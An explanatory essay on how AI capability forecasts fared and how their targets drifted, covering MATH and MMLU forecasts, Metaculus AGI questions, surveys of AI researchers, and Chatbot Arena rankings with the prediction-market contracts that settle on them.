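Part of the explanation for MATH is that the starting score was misleading. The 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, which was already an old and small model in 2021, and few people had tried anything better. Forecasters who extrapolated from that score were relying on a number that reflected how little effort had been made. Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, later raised the score to 50.3%.

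Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and reviewed them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). They held up well, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4%, at the 66th. Metaculus users did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters made new predictions in 2022 and again set MMLU far too low. Their July median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

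The first review concluded that machine-learning researchers would probably have done worse than the contest's forecasters, but the second found that experts did better than generalists. As Steinhardt notes, the first conclusion was based mostly on hallway conversations and the second on written forecasts with some money at stake, so the reversal does not necessarily mean that experts had improved.

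Steinhardt also compared his reasoning with what happened. The 2023 record on MATH came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write out solutions step by step. He had anticipated a larger model and improved written reasoning, but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too. His forecast was about right partly because he had assumed only some of the improvements on his list would happen, and most did.

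### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments). According to Hadshar's account, written with the institute, participants went through four stages, working in teams, revising their own forecasts and writing down their reasons. The institute rewarded accuracy and also gave prizes for good written arguments, because it wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other.

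Most of the tournament concerned risks such as nuclear war and pandemics, but it included questions on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Participants also forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students.

Minerva appeared during the first stage. According to Steinhardt, superforecasters in that stage put only a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% in 2024, a threshold less than five points above Minerva's result. They raised their forecasts by the final stage, but these were still lower than those of the AI experts, whose median for 2024 was about 80%.

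Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on every question, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed on all four questions, so the misses are not independent. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

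Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not clearly beat the program. Forecasters have since had some success with AI tests. For example, the median forecast for FrontierMath in the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed was nearly exact.

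In both exercises the tests stayed the same, so the misses were errors about how fast scores would rise. The one real dispute over the rules shows how easily the target could have changed. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code scored 84.3% on MATH, against the official record of 69.6%. A reader of Steinhardt's review asked why this did not count, since nothing in the Metaculus question excluded it. The answer was that a comment on an older question had banned calculators in early 2022, because a program can find some answers by trying a thousand possibilities, which tests very little mathematics. Without that comment, the question could have resolved almost 15 points higher.

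### What a high MATH score was supposed to mean

Models reached the forecast scores early, but without the abilities people had expected to accompany them. In 2021 Steinhardt wrote that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half of MATH and "super-impressed" by one that solved 80%. He thought the forecast trend was consistent with reaching 80% by about 2028. At least one person told his group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. A Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist had scored about 90%, so a model with that score seemed likely to be a very good mathematician.

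Some people went further and treated the score as a sign of how close general AI was. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu responded to a post that gave more than a 30% chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They offered to bet that no more than one of seven things would happen by the start of 2026. The seven included a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator, a score above 80% on every MMLU subject, an Olympiad gold medal, and a robot that could wash dishes, take them out of a dishwasher and put them away. Barnett explained that a system only a few steps from general intelligence should be able to do all seven very easily.

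Minerva's result came out about three months later, and Barnett then read through the MATH problems for the first time. Many required only substituting numbers into a standard formula. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the bet by 2026 to about 50%, but wrote that the main lesson was that MATH was "surprisingly easy", not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. He later estimated that about 80% of the problems were this simple, so a score above 90% required only basic competence at competition problems. Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded in December.

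Between the offer and the concession, the problems stayed the same, but Barnett changed his view of how much a high score on them would prove, which is target drift. He admitted that he could have avoided it by reading the problems before betting. One of the people betting against him disagreed with his new interpretation. This person argued that the old record came from such a weak model that much of the ability must have been there all along, and that Barnett should therefore expect general AI much sooner.

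Before Minerva, Barnett had already written that AI could do well on a handful of tests long before it transformed the economy, and that people usually invent a harder test whenever a model masters one. It would therefore be unfair to say that he simply changed his target after losing. His later forecasts depended heavily on the definition of general AI. His median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if the term meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming human life.

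Olympiad results can be used to check the original interpretation of MATH scores. By June 2024 a model had scored about 90% on MATH, the same as the human gold medallist. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems first performed at gold-medal level at the Olympiad 13 months later, in July 2025. A person who scores 90% on MATH may be able to solve much harder problems than the test contains, but the same score is weaker evidence of that ability in a model. AI nevertheless kept improving at mathematics, and in September 2026 Epoch AI announced a test of 68 significant problems posed by Paul Erdős, all of which had been unsolved the month before. By then a test of well-known school problems could not have shown much about the best models, whatever forecasters had once expected of it.

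### Contamination and faulty questions

Problems with a test can also change what its scores mean. One such problem is contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model would normally solve 60% of a test but has memorised the answers to a randomly chosen fifth of it. It scores $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6$, or 68%. The eight extra points look like progress, and they can grow as more copies of the questions appear online, even though the test's version number stays the same.

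Steinhardt's contest did not allow models to train on the test questions, and Barnett and Besiroglu's bet had a similar rule. Such rules are hard to enforce when developers do not reveal their training data. In 2023, for example, Steinhardt could not tell how much mathematical text GPT-4 had been trained on. Still, the rules sometimes excluded results. The project that set the 69.6% record had another method that scored about ten points higher, but it did not count because its training data broke the rules.

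Faulty checks can raise or lower benchmark scores. After making the bet, Barnett discovered that incorrect programs could pass all the checks in APPS, a set of coding problems on his list. A model could therefore have reached his 80% threshold with code that did not work. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some checks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that scores on this test increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code a model had already seen in training.

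These faults are common. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, though this figure includes ambiguous questions and unbalanced samples as well as contamination and wrong answers. The affected benchmarks were more saturated but also older, at 52 months on average compared with 31 for the rest. Models may have learned to exploit the flaws, or researchers may have had more time to find flaws in the older ones.

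Errors in a test's answer key matter most for high scores. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that answers 40% of the questions correctly loses about two points, which hardly affects a forecast. But a model that answers every question correctly scores only 95%, so a forecast of 98% could come true only if a model reproduced some of the key's errors, for instance because it had memorised them.

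## Long-range questions about human-level AI that outlived their tests

Questions about MATH scores ran for a few years, and their subject was the test itself. In 2020 Metaculus opened a question on a much larger subject: when will the first "weakly general" AI system be publicly known? No leaderboard records general intelligence, so the question's author chose four tests and required a single system to pass all of them. The system must:

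- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which test common sense
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

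The author expected a typical college-educated person to find all four easy.

### The four tests

The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges exchanged typed messages with a chatbot and a human and tried to tell them apart. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) describes the final, which had four judges, four bots and four humans, with 25 minutes of questioning in each round. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The contest dropped its judges in 2019 and then closed, so nobody can win the prize any more, although someone could stage a similar test.

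Luck matters in such a small contest. If a bot is so good that the judges can only guess, each of the four has a 50% chance of taking it for the human. The chance that it fools at least two is 11/16, or 69%, so a perfect imitator would fail almost a third of the time. The criteria do not specify how often counts as "reliably".

This is probably the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one, so a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing it. Chatbots also give themselves away through behavior their developers intended, such as refusing to explain how to make a chemical weapon or knowing the exact population of Norway. A developer could probably train much of this out, but has little commercial reason to. Models have passed easier versions of the test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, found that judges took GPT-4.5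 for the human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted five minutes and the judges were not experts.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers interpret by common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The criteria accept Winogrande, a large collection of such sentences that is still publicly available. OpenAI's technical report gives GPT-4 a score of 87.5% on it, just below the threshold, but Google had already passed 90% in 2022 with a model trained on these sentences, so ability is probably no longer the obstacle.

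The question's SAT condition is hard to judge because it limits how many SAT exams a model can have in its training data. A model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen more than ten, and developers rarely disclose enough for anyone to check. The required score is not the obstacle, since 600 was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016 and GPT-4 scored 700. The exam has since moved to a digital format, but the question specifies papers from about 2015 to 2020, which still exist. The training-data limit made sense in 2020 as a guard against memorised answers, but it may now exclude every frontier model, however good at mathematics.

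Montezuma's Revenge is also still available. Go-Explore, a program from Uber, got through the 24 rooms of the first level in 2018, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play. General models have since become much better at games. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. That suggests a model may be able to learn Montezuma's Revenge too, but it does not show that the criterion has been met, because the criterion requires learning this particular game. It is also unclear whether a model that had already read guides to the game would count as having learned it in 100 hours.

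All four results must come from one system, integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees in the game. This rules out a bundle of separate programs, but a developer could still train one model on exactly these tasks. As of December 2026, a positive answer therefore depends less on further advances in AI than on whether someone builds a system to fit the criteria and enters it in a suitable Turing test.

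### The companion question

Metaculus has a harder question about the first "general" AI system. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy from 15 March 2026, when the question was still open. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, and use a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions. It must also average at least 90% on MMLU, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of the APPS coding problems on the first attempt.

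OpenAI reported MMLU averages above 90% in September 2024. The 75% minimum for each subject may be harder to meet, because enough errors in one subject's answer key could keep even a perfect model below it. APPS can instead overstate a model's ability, because incorrect programs can pass its checks.

The Ferrari task requires controlling a robot, so an AI that could do every office job would still fail without that ability. But every task on the list is fairly short, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do a job that takes weeks of connected work. The question could therefore resolve much later than an economically important system arrives, or somewhat earlier.

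This question is better protected against the loss of a test because Metaculus can accept a "sufficiently similar" Turing test or assembly task. A credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts, can also settle it. If a test disappears, though, the outcome depends partly on what the people resolving the question consider similar or credible at the time.

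### How the medians moved

The community median is the date by which Metaculus users collectively give a 50% chance of a positive answer. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) recorded the medians for weak AGI and AGI ten days after GPT-4's release. *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (Lifeboat Foundation, 2023) gives the weak AGI median from that July and reports that it was about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020.

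| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 |
| March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Early 2025 | | Mid-2030 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |

The large fall came before mid-2023. After that the medians moved in both directions, and the date for general AI was about two years later in March 2026 than in early 2025. Yet *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all underestimated the pace of progress.

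The date may have moved later without anyone becoming more pessimistic, because when a question stays open, the probability that forecasters had placed on dates now past has to move to later ones. In early 2025, the middle half of the forecast for general AI ran from December 2026 to March 2039. If 10% to 15% of the probability was on dates before March 2026, removing it would by itself move the median from mid-2030 to 2032 or early 2033.

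### Written criteria or the general idea

People often cite these medians as forecasts of AGI. One writer cited a Metaculus median as a forecast that AI better than humans at all relevant tasks would arrive in 2042, and a reader objected that the question's criteria didn't require this. A harder problem is that the forecasters themselves may not be predicting when the criteria will be met.

Critics argue that forecasters would have been less confident in such early dates if they had read the conditions and taken them literally. In 2023 users gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four weak criteria by July 2024. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* says it is hard to imagine how a bot could withstand expert judges by then. In 2024 another critic argued that users should have expected a later date than 2027 unless they thought chatbots would soon stop failing the Turing test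 by refusing requests. The same critic thought frontier models were very unlikely to meet the limit on SAT exams.

Defenders reply that experienced Metaculus users are used to gaps between a question's title and its rules, and that the site scores them on the rules. One of them considered Montezuma's Revenge an important requirement and thought the question would be far from AGI without it. But the incentive to forecast by the rules is weaker for a question that may take a decade to resolve than for one that closes next month. An early date can also reflect a reasonable belief that AI capable of much harder work will soon exist and that someone will then bother to run the tests.

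The medians cannot settle this dispute, because a forecast of 2032 could come from a user who read the rules and expects a system to pass the Ferrari test that year, or from one who ignored the rules and expects AGI that year.

If forecasters follow the question's written rules, an accurate citation is "Metaculus users expect one system to pass these tests by 2032". The resolution will eventually show how accurate they were, but the date should not be used in claims about AI replacing workers. If they follow the general idea of AGI instead, the median is closer to an opinion poll in which each respondent uses their own definition, and the resolution will not show whether they were right. A mixture of the two is worse, because the median could be a date that almost nobody expects for either event. For example, if half the users expect the tests to be passed in about 2036 and the other half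 expect AGI in about 2028, the median could fall in 2032.

Forecasters still disagree when a question's wording is fixed. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament answered a question with essentially the same criteria as the companion question. Their median forecast was a 25% chance by 2048, while in March 2023 Metaculus users gave a 50% chance by about 2033. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two forecasts explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Sarma and colleagues find that people who share definitions, training and data often still reach very different conclusions.

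### The surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid the problem of resolution because nobody has to decide when their definitions have been met. The largest survey series began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. The survey had two versions of the question about human-level AI.

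One version concerned high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other concerned full automation of labour, defined as the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also include an instruction to respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although its definition includes no such requirement.

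| Survey | High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap is hard to justify from the definitions. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap.

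The difference between the two groups' answers probably comes from how respondents understood the questions or what the survey showed them first, rather than from different beliefs. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey assigns its questions at random, so the 1,714 people who answered about tasks and the 774 who answered about occupations should have held similar views on average.

The survey presented the two versions differently. It told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the version about tasks. Respondents who received the version about occupations began by giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think about the hardest cases.

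The effect of question format is easier to measure. Some respondents named a year for a given probability, and others gave a probability for a given year. For machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. Format cannot explain the gap between tasks and occupations, though, because the survey used both formats for each.

The gap between forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations also appears in the raw answers, so the statistical method does not create it. Adamczewski (2024) examined those answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among respondents who named a year, the median for a 50% chance was 20 years for all tasks and 70 for all occupations. Among those who gave probabilities, the median respondent put a 50% chance on all tasks within 40 years, but only 10% on all occupations within 50. Opinion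 about occupations was also polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of answers was near 0% and another near 100%, so a single date such as 2116 describes few respondents' views.

Most of the 69-year gap therefore probably reflects how people read the questions, rather than a belief that machines will master every task that long before they can do every job. The 2047 date is not necessarily closer to respondents' real opinion than 2116, because they may have answered the question about tasks too quickly, and the list of jobs may have made them think harder. Adamczewski combines the two versions and gets a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also finds that the version about tasks has received far more publicity, so the public has mostly heard the earlier date.

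The change between 2022 and 2023 is easier to interpret because the definitions stayed the same. The date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations 48 years earlier, but in each case the remaining time fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24 and from 142 to 93. The organisers had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the original two answered much as the others did. The shift therefore looks like a real change of opinion in the year that ChatGPT became widely known.

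The researchers now expected human-level AI much sooner, but their forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

### A definition for 2026

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results when it described its methods in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

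The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

Comparing 2050 with the 2047 of the 2023 survey does not reveal whether experts have changed their minds. The 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees this century, which leaves out the 20% chance that it does not. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, at about 2057. The definition behind the 2050 date is also easier to meet in that it excludes physical work, but stricter in that the system must be on sale and a panel must recognise it.

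Even here, a short description can drift from the full definition. A footnote in the institute's summary describes the system as one that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the definition's 90th percentile.

### Whether to revise the criteria

One argument for freezing criteria is accountability. A forecaster who predicted 2027 in 2024 should be judged by the 2024 criteria. An editor who can replace the Loebner test after seeing which models exist can also change who was right. Frozen wording also makes forecasts comparable over time. The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is informative only because both used the same definition of machine intelligence.

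But fixed criteria can also preserve mistakes, and a consistent series of forecasts is of little use if nobody needs the answer any more. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 survey, including those AI might already have mastered. Metaculus still limits SAT exams, although the limit is now a better indication of what the training data contains than of mathematical ability.

Revising a question while it is open to forecasts is a poor remedy, because its median then combines forecasts made under different rules. It is better to leave the old question open and start another beside it. Metaculus users did this when they considered the existing AGI question out of date, writing a new one with a fuller definition. While both are open, the difference between their medians on the same day estimates how much the definition matters. In mid-2024, for instance, the median date for the companion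 question, which has harder criteria, was about five years later than the median for the weak AGI question.

The 2026 survey compares AI with what professionals could do in 2025, so the standard will not rise as people become more productive with AI. A panel will decide whether AI meets the definition. The question can therefore still be resolved if a particular test becomes unavailable, but the result will depend on how future panellists interpret a definition written in 2026.

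## Votes by chat users and the markets that settle on them, 2023 to 2026

Many requests to a chatbot, such as writing a speech or planning a holiday, have no single right answer to test against. In April 2023 the research organisation LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes on their answers. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any request and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site hides the models' names until after the vote so that their reputations cannot influence it, and its operators filter out conversations that mention a model's name. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

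### From votes to a score

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength $\xi$ and assumes that only the gap between two strengths affects who wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

This is the logistic curve again, with an opponent in place of a task. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once. It can compare two models that never met, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. The published Arena score $R$ puts these strengths on the scale that chess ratings use:

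$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

For a lead of 100 points, $10^{-0.25}$ is 0.562, so the stronger model wins $1/1.562$, or 64%, of the votes that pick a winner. With a 10-point lead, it wins 51.4%. In the invented example of companies A and B, B's 30-point lead would give it 54% of the votes against A.

Small leads take many votes to confirm. With $n$ votes between two close models, the standard error of the win rate is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so showing that a 51.4% win rate differs from 50% by two standard errors takes about 4,800 votes. The site's ranks allow for this uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place.

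### A score relative to rivals and voters

Adding 100 points to every score would not change the predicted win rates, so the operators have to choose where the scale starts. If every model on the site improved equally, the scores might not change. New models get higher scores when voters prefer them to old ones, but the size of their lead depends on what people ask and who votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the share of Chatbot Arena requests in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that was unusually good at Russian would have won more often as a result, even if it had not changed. If the site had already retired that model, the model's score would still reflect the earlier mix of requests.

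The voters' standards rose too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged about 17% over the period and, for the same pair, rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters, identified by network address, became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The trend remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the requests.

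Over the same period the models improved a great deal. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 points. Yet voters called both answers bad 19.4% of the time in the first month and 20.6% in the last. A 2023 forecast that users would reject far fewer answers a year later would have been wrong despite this improvement.

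The Arena score avoids this problem because it uses comparisons, but it cannot by itself show how far AI has progressed. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, a 100-point difference means the same odds of winning a vote anywhere on the scale. The score is then an interval scale for voters' preferences, but not necessarily for capability, because a large improvement in advanced mathematics wins few votes from people who ask for recipes.

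### The case for votes

Votes nevertheless solve several problems with exams. Users keep writing new requests, so the test stays current and developers cannot simply memorise an answer key. The requests can also be open-ended. The measure is hard to saturate because there is no maximum score, and a better model can still beat the current best one. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

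The study of rising standards also supports the ranking. In 2024, users increasingly voted "both are bad" on the same pairs of models, but when they did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often as before.

These advantages have limits. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests their company received through the site in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January, so a developer that has one month's requests already has part of the next month's test. Votes can also stop measuring ability without reaching any maximum. When two models both answer an ordinary question correctly, the user has to choose on some other basis, such as length, layout or tone.

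### Style control

LMSYS tried to separate these influences in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adjusts the scores for the length of each answer and for its headings, bold text and lists. It adds terms for these features to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

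Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers' values on one feature, divided by the sum of those values and then normalised. Before normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 in length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The program estimates $\gamma$, how much each feature helps, together with the models' strengths. Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031.

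The votes stayed the same, but the ranking changed:

| Model | Original rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Three models that had tied for sixth place were now up to 14 places apart. A July 2024 forecast that Grok-2 mini would make the top ten could have been right or wrong, depending on which column the judge used.

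The adjustment may also remove some real quality. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer but can also improve it, and LMSYS acknowledged that its method cannot fully separate length from quality. The operators later extended the idea to emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025).

Style control began as an option. By September 2025 it was the default, according to the rules of Polymarket's *Will Alibaba have the top AI model on September 30*. Rankings from before and after the switch were therefore calculated differently, even though both were called "the Arena ranking."

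### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in votes by chat users. This puzzled users who did not find it better than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a likely reason was that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" rather than the one it had released to the public.

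On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying that Meta should have made clear that the entry was customised to please voters. The operators published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, added the public version to the site and promised to change their rules. A forecaster who correctly predicted that Meta would reach second place could still have been wrong about any model that people could use.

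### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues published a broader criticism later that month. They combined records of two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the site, which they disclosed. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its competitors.

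The paper found that some companies tested many private versions of a model on the site and then published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Even if all the versions are equally good, some will score higher by chance, so the highest score tends to overstate how good the model is.

Singh and colleagues showed the role of luck by entering one small model twice without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The operators, by then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is true, but a company can benefit from noise if it chooses which scores to publish. If it tested 27 equally good versions with a standard error of 10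 points, roughly what those intervals imply, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, equivalent to winning 53% of votes against an equal model.

The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. The paper is inconsistent, giving a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that both figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes come in.

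New votes remove the effect of luck but not real differences in how much voters like each version. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, and the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena thinks it is good that the site helps companies find their best version. This selection is less helpful to someone forecasting capability, because a company can climb the ranking by picking the most likeable of several equally capable models.

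The other main complaint was unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, partly because their models appeared more often. A model from one of these companies could appear in as many as 34% of a day's contests, while the highest daily rate for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. The operators had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but had officially listed only 47 as retired.

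LMArena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for. It also said that open models had received 40.9% of contests, and that the paper had wrongly put their share at 8.8%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for open-weight models, whose parameters are free to download. The total of 38.6% is close to LMArena's figure.

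To test whether Arena data help, Singh and colleagues trained copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with one of Meta's models on 500 difficult requests from the site. The copy trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Its MMLU score was slightly lower, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%, so the gain did not carry over to exams. As LMArena pointed out, the judge was another AI model rather than the site's users. The result shows that a developer can train for this kind of request, but not how many points the training would add to a real Arena score.

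LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said it would label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions at once.

### Contracts on the best AI model

Traders on prediction markets bet on which company will have the "best" AI model on a given date. A contract pays one dollar if the named company wins, so a price of 67 cents means roughly a 67% chance. Most contracts use the Arena ranking to decide the winner, but their exact rules for doing so differ.

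Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* and *Which company has the top AI model end of January?* give earlier rules. Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* and *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* give later ones. Solflare's *Best AI in Feb 2026?* has its own tie-breaking rule.

| Contract | Style control | Decided by | In a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
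| "Best", October 2025 | Off | Score | Alphabetical order |
| "Top", January 2026 | On | Score | Alphabetical order |
| "Best", February 2026 (Solflare) | Off | Rank | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
| "Top", June 2026 | On | Rank | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order |
| "Best", December 2026 | Off | Rank | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order |

"Best" and "top" mean the same thing in ordinary English, but on Polymarket they came to refer to two different rankings.

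The change from score to rank can change the winning company only if the leading scores are equal after rounding. No model can be statistically better than the one with the highest score, so that model always ranks first, perhaps jointly, and the higher score breaks any tie for first place. If the rounded scores were equal, Anthropic would have beaten Google alphabetically under the older rule, whereas the newer rule uses the decimals first.

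Polymarket may have changed the rules of one market while traders held positions in it. *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of June* (2025) opened in October 2025, when the monthly contracts used scores, but by May 2026 its rules used rank.

Style control could change the winner more easily, but the two kinds of contract are not known to have disagreed in any month. Both results are available for only two months. In September 2025 Google won both contracts, including Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?*, which had style control on. In February 2026 Anthropic won both. Google also won with style control off in October and November 2025, and with it on in December and January, but the matching results for those four months are missing.

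First place may be less sensitive to the adjustment than lower places. The same model led both rankings in August 2024, while others moved by up to 12 places. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025) shows a similar pattern on 25 June 2025. Google held the top two places in both rankings, but xAI's best model was joint third in one and seventh in the other. A contract on which companies were in the top three that day could have settled differently depending on the ranking used, but a contract on the winner would not have.

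The date on which a contract checks the table can matter more than the formula. According to Singh and colleagues, a Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model overtook it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead on 21 November. A contract that checked the table on 20 November could therefore have paid out on a different company from one that checked it a day later. Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* avoided this by paying out on every company that reached first place at any time in 2025, so it could have several winners.

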